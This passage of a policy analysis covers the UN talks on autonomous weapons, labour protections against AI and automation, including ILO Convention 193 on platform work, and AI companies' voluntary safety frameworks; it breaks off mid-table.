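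At the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, most members wanted a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022). Several military powers objected, including Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the conference agreed only to a mandate to "consider proposals".

A state can object to procedure as easily as to substance. In March 2022, shortly after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to adopt the agenda of a five-day meeting, saying that sanctions had kept its delegates from travelling to Geneva. The dispute took up two days, and the members spent the other three in closed informal sessions with no official standing. In July, Russia and India tried to stop campaign groups from commenting on the draft report. Germany proposed 20 days of meetings for 2023, but Russia and a few others objected,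 and the members left without agreeing on whether to meet for 20 days or 10.

Human Rights Watch adds that the veto is unequal in practice, because a great power can block a text with little hesitation while a small state would risk offending allies it depends on.

The talks made slow progress. In 2023 the CCW's members asked its Group of Governmental Experts, the committee working on autonomous weapons, to put together the elements of a possible instrument by 2026. The group agreed on them on 4 September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026; roughly "No agreement to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons"), a Japanese news report on the conference documents. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator stepping in. Under the elements, states should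 keep such weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

Because the group works by consensus, its agreement on this text means that the United States, Russia and China did not object. The REAIM summit in Spain seven months earlier achieved less, because the United States and China both declined to sign.

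The experts reached unanimity by agreeing to less. The ICRC complained in a paper for the conference that they had confirmed general principles of the law of war without agreeing what to prohibit. The ICRC wanted two bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second had wide support, but the experts left it out.

The agreed description also leaves out any attack in which a person chooses the specific target and when to strike. According to *Killerroboter* (2026), a report from the Geneva conference in the Swiss weekly WOZ, American forces used AI to help select about a thousand targets on the first day of their attack on Iran. If an officer approved each target and its timing, the CCW's text covers none of those strikes, however little time the officer had to decide. They belong to the General Assembly's separate track on military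 AI.

### The mandate of November 2026

The members met for their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In a paper submitted on 4 November, the United States had favored a non-binding text, arguing that governments could revise it as technology changes and apply it at once without ratification. It saw no proof that new legal limits were necessary and thought careful use of autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a new protocol with a deadline. They wanted to settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations rather than in another round of discussion.

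Most governments were closer to the seven. On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published its own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

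Neither figure shows how many states would sign a strict treaty. A government can vote to negotiate an instrument while hoping it will be voluntary, so 98 is the better estimate of support for binding rules, though it is probably too high.

Russia opened the conference by demanding a change in the rules of procedure to keep observers such as the EU from speaking, WOZ reports. From the second day, the members negotiated on autonomous weapons in informal sessions closed to the public. They never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference, according to 日本時事新聞.

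At a reception on the first evening, the Swiss diplomat Reto Wollenmann showed colleagues a paragraph he had just written on his phone. Under his proposal, states would open the way to negotiations and decide later whether the result would be legally or only politically binding. The final mandate keeps this idea in weaker wording. Some countries objected to "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", as the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained in The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The table compares the mandate with the proposals listed by 日本時事新聞.

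| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | Text of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

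The experts will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for ten days in 2028. In their report, they are to recommend whether the members should adopt the text as a binding protocol. They must agree on that recommendation by consensus, so a state that refused the word "negotiate" in 2026 can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028.

Reports differ on who was responsible. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), which reproduces a Swissinfo report, lists the United States among the opponents. Jurist names both countries and adds that Russia considers the existing laws of war sufficient. The conference's final document names no objector. Consensus makes it easy to leave this unclear, because a government that is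 content with another's objection can keep quiet.

Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward". Negotiators told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that it was better than nothing and that it showed UN disarmament talks could still function. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing".

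Both judgements are defensible. Under the previous mandate the experts could only collect elements, and now they will write the instrument. The supporters of a treaty also got a report in 2028 instead of the five-year programme that the United States had proposed. But the United States kept its ten days a year and did not commit to a binding result, although most other governments in the room wanted one.

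### Landmines and cluster munitions

Twice before, supporters of banning a weapon gave up on the CCW and wrote a treaty elsewhere. In May 1996 its members adopted new limits on landmines that fell far short of a ban. That October, 75 states met in Ottawa, and the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a full ban. They agreed on the text in September 1997, and 121 states signed it in December, 14 months after his invitation.

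Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, some of which lie unexploded for years. In November 2006, after Israel had used them widely in Lebanon, several CCW members opposed negotiating a protocol on them. On the last day of the conference, Norway announced that it would start its own process. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed the effort in Oslo, and in May 2008, 107 states adopted a convention at the final conference in Dublin.

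Both coalitions allowed only governments that had endorsed the aim of a ban to participate fully in the last round, though others could attend as observers. A two-thirds majority could decide questions of substance. The coalitions never used that rule, but the risk of being outvoted gave reluctant delegations a reason to compromise. The United States joined the final talks on landmines and asked for a geographic exception and looser definitions, but it did not get them and did not sign.

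| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW outcome that fell short | May 1996: limits, no ban | November 2006: no mandate to negotiate | December 2021 and November 2026: no mandate to negotiate |
| Process outside the CCW | October 1996, led by Canada | February 2007, led by Norway | None |
| Treaty text | September 1997 | May 2008 | None |
| Months from CCW outcome to text | 16 | 18 | 59 since December 2021, without a text |
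| Major powers outside | United States, Russia, China | United States, Russia, China | Not applicable |

By 2022, Human Rights Watch was crediting the landmine treaty with the destruction of more than 55 million stockpiled mines and a marked fall in new victims. Members of the cluster munitions convention had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks, and nobody had reported a member using the weapon.

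Russia never joined the treaties banning cluster munitions and landmines, and it has used both weapons in Ukraine since 2022. Five states that border Russia have since left one or both treaties. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Of the five, only Finland endorsed the voluntary text on military AI in February 2026. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the landmine treaty, which has no provision for suspension and does not let a state at war complete a withdrawal.

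About 160 states remain in the landmine treaty, so the withdrawals have not undone it, but they do show a weakness. Several members had given up a weapon that a hostile neighbour kept, and they left once they thought an invasion was possible.

### Should willing states leave again?

Human Rights Watch argued in 2022 that supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons should do what Canada and Norway had done, or ask the General Assembly to open negotiations. It said they would need a common aim, majority voting, a firm deadline, and wide participation by states and campaign groups.

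Human Rights Watch also answered the objections it expected to starting a second process. Some CCW members had said privately that this would look like bad faith after they had spent years asking for progress in the first. Human Rights Watch replied that the goal matters more than the forum, and that the members' own 2019 principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework", which leaves room for others. In response to the concern that a treaty from outside the UN would carry less authority, it pointed out that the landmine treaty had 164 members and the CCW 126.

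The objection about the major powers is harder to answer. Russia, North Korea and Japan's ally the United States voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. 日本時事新聞 argues that if those states stayed out, a protocol would limit Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. In 2024 the Japanese government told the UN that it wanted effective rules, not legally binding provisions, and that the states with the most advanced technology had to take part. The newspaper finds this position reasonable but thinks the government should say before March 2027 whether it still holds it.

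Human Rights Watch replied that any state could join a new process and that users and producers of cluster munitions had done so in Oslo. It also expected a strong treaty to influence states that did not join by making the worst weapons disreputable. It said many countries outside the convention that kept stocks of cluster munitions were phasing them out. The war in Ukraine has weakened this argument. The United States, which had not exported cluster munitions for years, began sending them to Ukraine in July 2023.

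The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 shows the limits of the method more clearly. The General Assembly opened the talks by majority vote, and negotiators finished within months, partly because the nuclear-armed states stayed away. By October 2022 the treaty had 68 members, none of which had nuclear weapons.

Autonomous weapons probably fall between these cases. Many armies and armed groups had used landmines, so a ban among willing states removed much of the harm even without the great powers. Only a few countries have the most advanced autonomous systems, and several of them oppose binding rules. But small drones are cheap, and software that lets them pick targets will spread to many of the states that would sign. A treaty could limit that spread, though it would do little about an arms race between the United States, China and Russia.

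Rules on autonomous weapons would also be harder to police than a ban on mines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a remotely controlled armed drone may look exactly like one that chooses its own targets, and an army may be able to make it autonomous with a software update. Autonomous weapons also cause no recognisable injury that campaigners could publicise, as they did with the lost limbs of mine victims.

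### Delay inside a forum

The CCW has worked on autonomous weapons almost continuously since 2014 with the decisive states present, so by a strict definition there has been no delay. That definition does not account for cases where a forum keeps working but cannot finish.

The consensus rule is probably only part of the reason for the slow progress. Disputed subjects move slowly on any agenda, and for years a treaty had too little support to succeed anywhere. In 2020 the campaigners counted 30 governments that wanted a ban, and no country had offered to lead treaty talks as Canada and Norway once did. Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 in favour of a new treaty in 2022, and the campaign's latest figure is 98. These counts use different definitions, but support has clearly grown, and the discussions in Geneva probably helped to win over some of those governments.

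The consensus rule did more harm after December 2021, when most members were ready to negotiate and a few were not. If the willing states had left then and negotiated at the pace of the two earlier treaties, they would have had a text by mid-2023. Instead, they are waiting for a report in 2028 that may not recommend a treaty. In 1996 and 2006 the CCW gave a clear answer, so the disappointed states could leave without seeming to abandon unfinished work. On autonomous weapons it has always offered a little more, first elements and now a draft, and each new mandate gives states a reason to stay. Even the 163 governments that voted in New York asked the CCW to negotiate instead of opening talks in the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto.

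By leaving the CCW, the states that want binding rules would have gained a treaty among themselves. No forum could have produced rules binding the United States and Russia, so the CCW cannot have delayed those. Wollenmann told WOZ that cooperation in Geneva is valuable in itself, because few talks on the laws of war still include the United States, China and Russia. The United States has left the World Health Organization and the Human Rights Council but still attends the CCW. Its own proposal suggests that in the CCW it might accept a voluntary text that governments can revise. If the experts deliver one in 2028, it will come five years after the REAIM summits' first voluntary text on military AI, although those summits began nine years after the CCW talks.

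## What happened to jobs and working conditions?

In June 2026, the United States voted at the ILO against a treaty on platform work, which people get through an app or website, and lost. No government has a veto at the ILO, whereas at the CCW the United States could hold up a treaty on autonomous weapons by objecting to it.

That treaty covers working conditions, including those of some data workers, who label training data and screen harmful material for AI companies. Governments have no comparable agreement on jobs lost to automation, and have mostly responded with studies and worker training. Labour became more prominent at the AI summits as catastrophic risk became less so, but no summit text requires anyone to protect jobs or improve workplaces.

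### Labour at the summits

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists many of them, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, the American union federation AFL-CIO, the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), Amnesty International, Liberty and Mozilla. Connected by Data, a British campaign for public influence over data and AI, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group.

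The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", while the companies that build frontier systems were helping to shape the rules. They also thought it dwelt too much on remote existential risks when employers were already using software to fire people and lenders were using it to profile loan applicants unfairly. They argued that tackling present harms would also "lay the foundations for managing future risks". That is plausible for some safeguards, since a company that must explain an automated dismissal has to keep records and put somebody in charge of the decision. It is less plausible for others, because employment rules would not reveal whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon.

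The Bletchley Declaration confirmed the complaint about jobs and working conditions. Governments mentioned employment once, in a list of areas of daily life, such as housing and transport, where AI was already in use. They acknowledged risks in those areas and welcomed work on them in existing forums, but did not name the forums. Their own programme of work covered only frontier AI.

France then made the future of work one of its five themes for the AI Action Summit in Paris. The signatories of the final statement listed six priorities, one of which was to encourage uses of AI that improve work and labour markets. They recognised that this would require more knowledge, which the network of observatories would supply. They did not decide who would belong to the network or pay for it, or what governments should do with its findings, and they did not mention data workers.

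Employers promised more in a separate document, the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025). The signatories pledged to involve workers' representatives in decisions about adopting AI, invest in training and protect staff from misuse of digital surveillance, but they did not promise to avoid redundancies. They also pledged to require their AI suppliers to respect global labour standards for data workers, including living wages and safe workplaces.

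More than 70 employers signed the pledge, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). A working group was to propose a short list of indicators by September 2025, and companies could then combine their self-assessments for the 2026 G7 summit in France. The pledge has no penalties and assigns no outsider to check the assessments. Christy Hoffman, who leads UNI, a global federation of service workers' unions, welcomed the pledge but said it was "not a replacement for regulation".

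In an analysis on the website of eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on online trade, the author praised the Paris summit for turning from speculative long-term risks to immediate matters such as jobs. The author also singled out US Vice-President JD Vance's promise to "guarantee American workers a seat at the table" in federal decisions on AI. Sixteen months later, the United States voted against the ILO treaty.

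The New Delhi declaration, from the AI Impact Summit, has a paragraph on "Human Capital" that calls for more AI skills, public awareness and vocational training, and encourages countries to work together on reskilling. It also takes note of voluntary principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development. The declaration does not use the words "jobs" or "workers", or explain why people might need new skills. *India AI Summit*, an assessment by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, found that labour displacement and poor conditions in data supply chains were marginal or absent across more than 500 sessions at the summit.

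| Text | Job loss | Data workers | What it commits anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Absent | Absent | Nothing on labour |
| Paris statement, 2025 | "Impacts of AI in the job market" | Absent | Support a network that collects evidence |
| Paris employers' pledge, 2025 | Retraining | Living wages, safe workplaces, basic labour rights | Measure the company's own progress |
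| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Reskilling | Absent | Nothing; endorsers "take note" of voluntary guidance |

### A treaty on platform work

The ILO had started work on labour and automation before Bletchley. In October 2022 it held a meeting of experts on platform work. According to Jeffrey Vogt of the Solidarity Center, an American labour-rights organisation, the meeting ended without conclusions after strong opposition from employers and a late-night walkout. In March 2023 the Governing Body decided, over employers' objections, that the conference should negotiate a standard. Delegates settled little beyond definitions and scope in 2025. On 12 June 2026 they adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, known as Convention 193.

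The ILO adopted its treaty on gig work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The American and New Zealand governments voted against it, and Canada, India, Japan and the United Kingdom were among those that abstained. Employers had resisted the negotiations from the beginning, but with only eight votes against, their delegates cannot have rejected the treaty as a group.

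The World Bank estimates that between 154 million and 435 million people work through platforms. The convention covers in-person work, such as driving and delivery, and online work, such as data labelling and content moderation. All platform workers have the right to organise and bargain collectively, and to protection from forced labour, child labour, discrimination and unsafe conditions. The convention guarantees a minimum wage and repayment of expenses only to employees.

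Platforms usually classify their workers as self-employed, which can affect whether they are guaranteed a minimum wage. Suppose a woman labels photographs for a platform that pays by the image, and she earns less than the minimum wage once she counts the time she spends waiting for tasks. The state must ensure that she receives the minimum if she is an employee, but it only has to consider extending the minimum to her if she is genuinely self-employed. Under Article 9, governments must ensure that platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how the work is done in practice rather than on what the platform calls them.

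The convention is also the first binding international labour standard to regulate automated management directly. Articles 13 to 17 set out the main duties:

- Platforms must tell workers and their representatives about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them or make decisions about their work.
- They must use those systems in ways that respect basic labour rights, so software may not single out union members for punishment, for example.
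- A worker can ask for a written explanation of a significant adverse decision, and for a review of non-payment, suspension or dismissal with "appropriate human involvement".
- Workers can see, correct and erase their personal data, and platforms may process it only for the legitimate purpose for which they collected it.
- Platforms may not suspend or remove a worker on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

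Vogt reads the phrase about human involvement as requiring a competent person with the authority to change the outcome. According to a more cautious analysis in the online magazine Bot Populi, a narrow reading would let a person simply approve whatever the software decided. Vogt's reading fits a right to review better, but courts and the ILO's experts have yet to interpret the phrase. Vogt also thinks this right covers all platform workers, while according to the Bot Populi analysis, the wording may leave it unclear whether the self-employed are included.

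The right to a review covers only the most severe decisions. A courier can ask for a review if a platform removes his account, but he may not have that right if its software gradually offers him fewer and worse-paid deliveries, even if he loses most of his income. Governments must also protect commercially sensitive information, which platforms can cite to withhold details of how their systems work. Unions can obtain information about the systems, but the convention gives them no right to be consulted before a platform changes them. Negotiators had planned a separate recommendation with more detailed guidance but ran out of time, and several proposed transparency rules were dropped along with it.

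Convention 193 takes effect 12 months after two states ratify it, according to The Express Tribune's *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at ILO*, so it cannot apply anywhere before June 2027. Countries may make limited exclusions if they justify them, which worried the ITUC's political director, Jeroen Beirnaert.

Even if every country ratified the convention, it would not cover most people who work under automated management. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights*, a legal commentary, cites a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90 per cent of the managers surveyed worked in firms that used at least one automated management tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the European countries. An office worker whose software ranks her performance has much the same difficulty as a courier, but the convention gives her no right to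 an explanation. The commentary suggests that judges and legislators could borrow the convention's rules for ordinary workplaces. EU law already gives some protection there, but it is spread across several acts with different conditions.

The AI summits, where unions had no vote, produced offers of study and training, while the ILO, where they did, produced a treaty. This contrast fits the idea that a forum's membership shapes its agenda. Another difference was that platform work had already led to lawsuits in many countries. But negotiations could start at the ILO because employers could not veto the agenda.

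### Data workers outside the platforms

In Kenya, for example, Convention 193 may not cover some data workers. It clearly covers those who take tasks through platforms. Others are office employees of outsourcing firms that contract with technology companies. The convention was not written with these firms in mind, and it probably does not cover them unless governments or courts read its definition of a platform broadly.

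One such firm, Sama, labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI train a filter for its chatbot. In January 2023 *Time* reported that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama also moderated Facebook posts for Meta, and the main court cases concern that work.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in Nairobi in May 2022 over his working conditions and his dismissal, which he said followed an attempt to form a union. About 185 other moderators sued in March 2023, after Sama closed its moderation business and dismissed them. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company and did not employ the moderators. The employment court rejected that argument in both cases, and the Court of Appeal agreed in September 2024. In evidence for the second case, a psychiatrist reported diagnosing post-traumatic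 stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators.

More than two years after Motaung sued, the parties had argued mainly about whether a Kenyan court could hear his case. The rulings on jurisdiction still matter beyond these cases, because a technology company that can be sued where its contractor's staff work can no longer assume that outsourcing removes its legal risk. But the rulings bind lower courts only in Kenya, and a company can move the work to another country where it can find trained staff.

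Data workers have also organised. On 1 May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Kenyan labellers later founded the Data Labelers Association, and in April 2025 UNI helped start a global alliance of content moderators' unions. These groups can publicise conditions and support lawsuits, but to bargain they need an employer willing to negotiate. The contractors that employ the workers often have little control over the price their clients pay.

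### Job loss: action plans and union contracts

The G7's labour ministers made the main intergovernmental effort to deal with AI across the whole labour market. In Cagliari in September 2024, they adopted a legally non-binding action plan for a "human-centered" use of AI at work. The G7's official union and employer groups, the L7 and B7, jointly called it the first international initiative of its type with a strong focus on labour, and welcomed the decision to have the ILO and the OECD report on its implementation. The two organisations' 2025 *Compendium of best practices* describes policies that G7 governments reported in a questionnaire, so it is useful for ideas but not as evidence that the policies worked.

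ILO director-general Gilbert Houngbo presented a report on AI and decent work to the same conference that adopted Convention 193. According to the ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026), he called for international cooperation to spread the benefits of AI, but the conference did not start negotiating a standard on job loss. The ILO's Termination of Employment Convention of 1982 requires employers who plan dismissals for technological reasons to inform and consult workers' representatives, but it binds only about 35 states, not including the United States.

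Unions have won firmer rules by bargaining with employers. The first prominent ones came from Hollywood in 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit. Film and television writers went on strike for almost five months from 2 May, and actors for almost four months from 14 July.

| Contract | People covered | Terms on AI or automation |
|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild of America, autumn 2023 | About 11,500 writers | Studios cannot credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and must disclose AI-generated material they hand over |
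| SAG-AFTRA, December 2023 | Union of about 160,000 performers | Studios need consent to make and use a digital replica of a performer, and must pay for it |
| Culinary Union, Las Vegas, late 2023 | About 40,000 hotel and casino staff | Severance pay of $2,000 per year of service for workers whose jobs technology eliminates |
| International Longshoremen's Association, February 2025 | About 45,000 dockworkers | No fully automated port equipment until 2030 |

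These clauses protect different things. The writers and actors mainly won control over how studios use AI in their work. Studios can still commission fewer scripts, and they can create an entirely artificial performer if they notify the union and offer to bargain over it. The Las Vegas workers accepted that some jobs would be lost and won compensation. Only the dockworkers got a type of machine banned, which they could do because a strike at the ports quickly disrupts trade.

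A union contract is legally binding, and a union can enforce it without waiting for a regulator. In late 2025, an arbitrator found that the American news company Politico had broken its contract with journalists by introducing AI products without the notice and human oversight it had promised. But union contracts expire. Both Hollywood contracts ended in 2026, so the unions had to bargain over AI again. Union contracts also cover few people, because only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union.

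### The precedent: trade and labour standards

Thirty years ago, trade ministers also had to decide whether to put labour on their agenda. The United States, France and some other rich countries wanted the WTO to discuss core labour standards, such as the right to form a union and the ban on forced labour. India, Malaysia and many other developing countries suspected that rich countries would use complaints about working conditions as an excuse to tax cheap imports. The WTO makes decisions by consensus, so the opponents could keep the subject off the agenda.

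In their Singapore declaration of 13 December 1996, ministers renewed their commitment to labour standards but named the ILO as "the competent body to set and deal with" them. They also rejected the use of these standards for protectionist purposes. During the WTO's 1999 meeting in Seattle, President Bill Clinton suggested that trade sanctions might one day enforce labour rights. Developing countries were furious, and the meeting collapsed amid this and other disputes.

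The ILO responded quickly, and in June 1998 its conference adopted the Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work by 273 votes to none, with 43 abstentions. Under the declaration, every member must respect four sets of rights, even if it has not ratified the treaties that contain them. They are freedom of association and collective bargaining, and freedom from forced labour, child labour and discrimination. In 2022 the conference added the right to a safe and healthy working environment. Convention 193 gives these rights to all platform workers, whatever their employment status, so the 1998 declaration still shapes new rules.

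The ILO lacked the WTO's means of enforcement. A country that wins a WTO dispute can raise tariffs on the loser's goods until the loser complies. The ILO relies on expert reports, public criticism and technical help. Its constitution lets it recommend stronger measures against a member that ignores a formal inquiry, but it first used that power in 2000, against Myanmar over forced labour.

Some enforcement returned through trade agreements between smaller groups of countries. The United States and Jordan put labour rights in the main text of their 2000 agreement, under the same dispute procedure as the trade rules. Early results were poor. In 2008, American and Guatemalan unions complained that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws, in the first case of its kind to reach a ruling. In 2017 a panel found failures at several workplaces but ruled against the United States because it had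 not proved that the failures affected trade between the two countries.

Negotiators learned from the case. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, lets the United States act against a single factory in Mexico that denies workers the right to organise, including by withholding tariff benefits from its goods. The United States first used this power in 2021, at a General Motors plant in Silao. Workers there voted out the old union contract that August and elected an independent union the following February, nine months after the American government intervened.

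The move to the ILO therefore produced a universal statement of rights within two years, while effective trade enforcement took more than twenty and came only between particular countries. The Singapore decision should not be blamed for all of that delay, since developing countries would probably have blocked binding labour rules in the WTO anyway. But rich countries had overcome similar resistance two years before Singapore to get the TRIPS agreement on patents, and they did not push as hard for workers.

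Convention 193 has the same weakness as the 1998 declaration, and a similar remedy is available. A government that ratifies it could write the convention's rules on automated management into trade agreements, and so reach platforms in countries that don't ratify it. The United States, which led the way in adding labour chapters to trade agreements, is unlikely to do this for a convention it voted against.

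### The missing white-collar jobs

The pressure to deal with job loss has since grown. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the American labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to companies hiring fewer people, not to layoffs.

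They do not claim that AI explains all of it. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The timing supports their caution, because ChatGPT was only five months old in April 2023 and few employers had reorganised work around it. Their evidence that AI contributed comes from job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. That comparison helps, but some of these industries, such as software, had also hired most heavily during the pandemic.

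A research brief from Stanford University's economic policy institute, SIEPR, described AI's effect on total employment as "likely small right now". The two findings are compatible, since 1.5 million is about 1 per cent of all American jobs and AI may account for only part of that number. But if the researchers are right that the gap comes from slower hiring, the protections workers have won so far do little about it, because severance pay, consultation before redundancies and the right to have a dismissal reviewed apply only to people who already have a job.

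The American response has come mainly from outside the federal government. Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, said in November that she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would address the disruption (The Harvard Crimson, *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively*, 2026). Her group started in June with more than $500 million for education and training (Boak, *AI is plowing through the workplace*, 2026). It works with officials in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Those companies have the data and jobs the project needs, but they also sell the technology suspected of causing the disruption, and they would gain if training took the place of taxes or limits on automation.

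Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, wants the government to aim for full employment. He proposes spending revenue from AI's productivity gains on new jobs in care, education and public services, rather than on cash payments to people without work. He argues that workers with several job offers can demand better wages and conditions, so the number of jobs also affects how employers treat the workers they already have.

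The UK government has begun by collecting information. Under its *AI adoption insights agreement*, companies share aggregated data on their use of AI with the government's AI Economics Institute. The data may include how they support staff and redesign their operations. The companies agreed to meet again after six months to review progress.

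## Do companies' own promises fill the gap?

Britain's agreement with AI companies on usage data is voluntary, and so are most of the promises those companies have made about the risks that governments left off their agendas. A unilateral commitment is a rule that a company announces for its own conduct, without a contract or statute to enforce it. Its value depends on what triggers it, who checks compliance and how easily the company can withdraw it.

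Anthropic published the first such rule for catastrophic risk in September 2023. If its tests showed that a new model could help somebody with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the policy required Anthropic to have filters against such requests and better protection against theft before it released the model. Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results, and its board could change the policy. Outsiders who disliked a decision could do little except complain in public. American regulators can pursue a company that deceives consumers, but a company that announces a change in advance is hard to accuse of deception.

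### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies turned this idea into a common promise. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit. It would set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model. No government has accepted a rule this strict at any of the summits.

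However, the companies would set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". A company could therefore keep the promise by choosing a threshold so high that none of its models would ever reach it. The companies would also explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part, and they could change their approach later if they published their reasons.

Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and the running list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, both by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Ten of the twelve were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two were Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic. Of the other six original signatories, IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published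 a framework for AI on its devices, and METR counted neither. Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had published no framework. Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, still lacked frameworks that November, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The deadline seems to have had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, but the other nine of the twelve were published after it, several in the days before the Paris summit. The number then stopped rising. The Paris programme had no place for companies to report back, so the eight that had missed the deadline did not have to explain themselves to ministers. A follow-up session might not have persuaded all of them to publish a framework, since some had no model near the frontier.

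Four leading developers also agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release. Six months later, three had yet to give Britain's institute the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### How good are the frameworks?

Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve published frameworks for SaferAI, a French non-profit. They assessed how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks and assigns responsibility for them, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for the Canadian company Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. They found many commitments too vague for an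 outsider to predict what a company would do, or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word.

These grades measure the documents, not how the companies behave. Campos also has a stake in the argument, because he criticised the lack of follow-up in Paris in his article for RUSI. A young field could hardly match the standards of aviation, and Schaffelder and colleagues allow for this. But they also calculated that a company adopting the best practices already in use among the twelve would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies could improve a good deal by copying their competitors.

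Several frameworks also let companies do less under certain conditions. In February 2025 Google wrote that whether it adopted the measures in its framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as this was "commercially practicable". In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These clauses are candid, but they weaken the promises when competition is most intense, which is when promises would be most useful.

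### What companies promised in New Delhi

The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists signatories including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian companies Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
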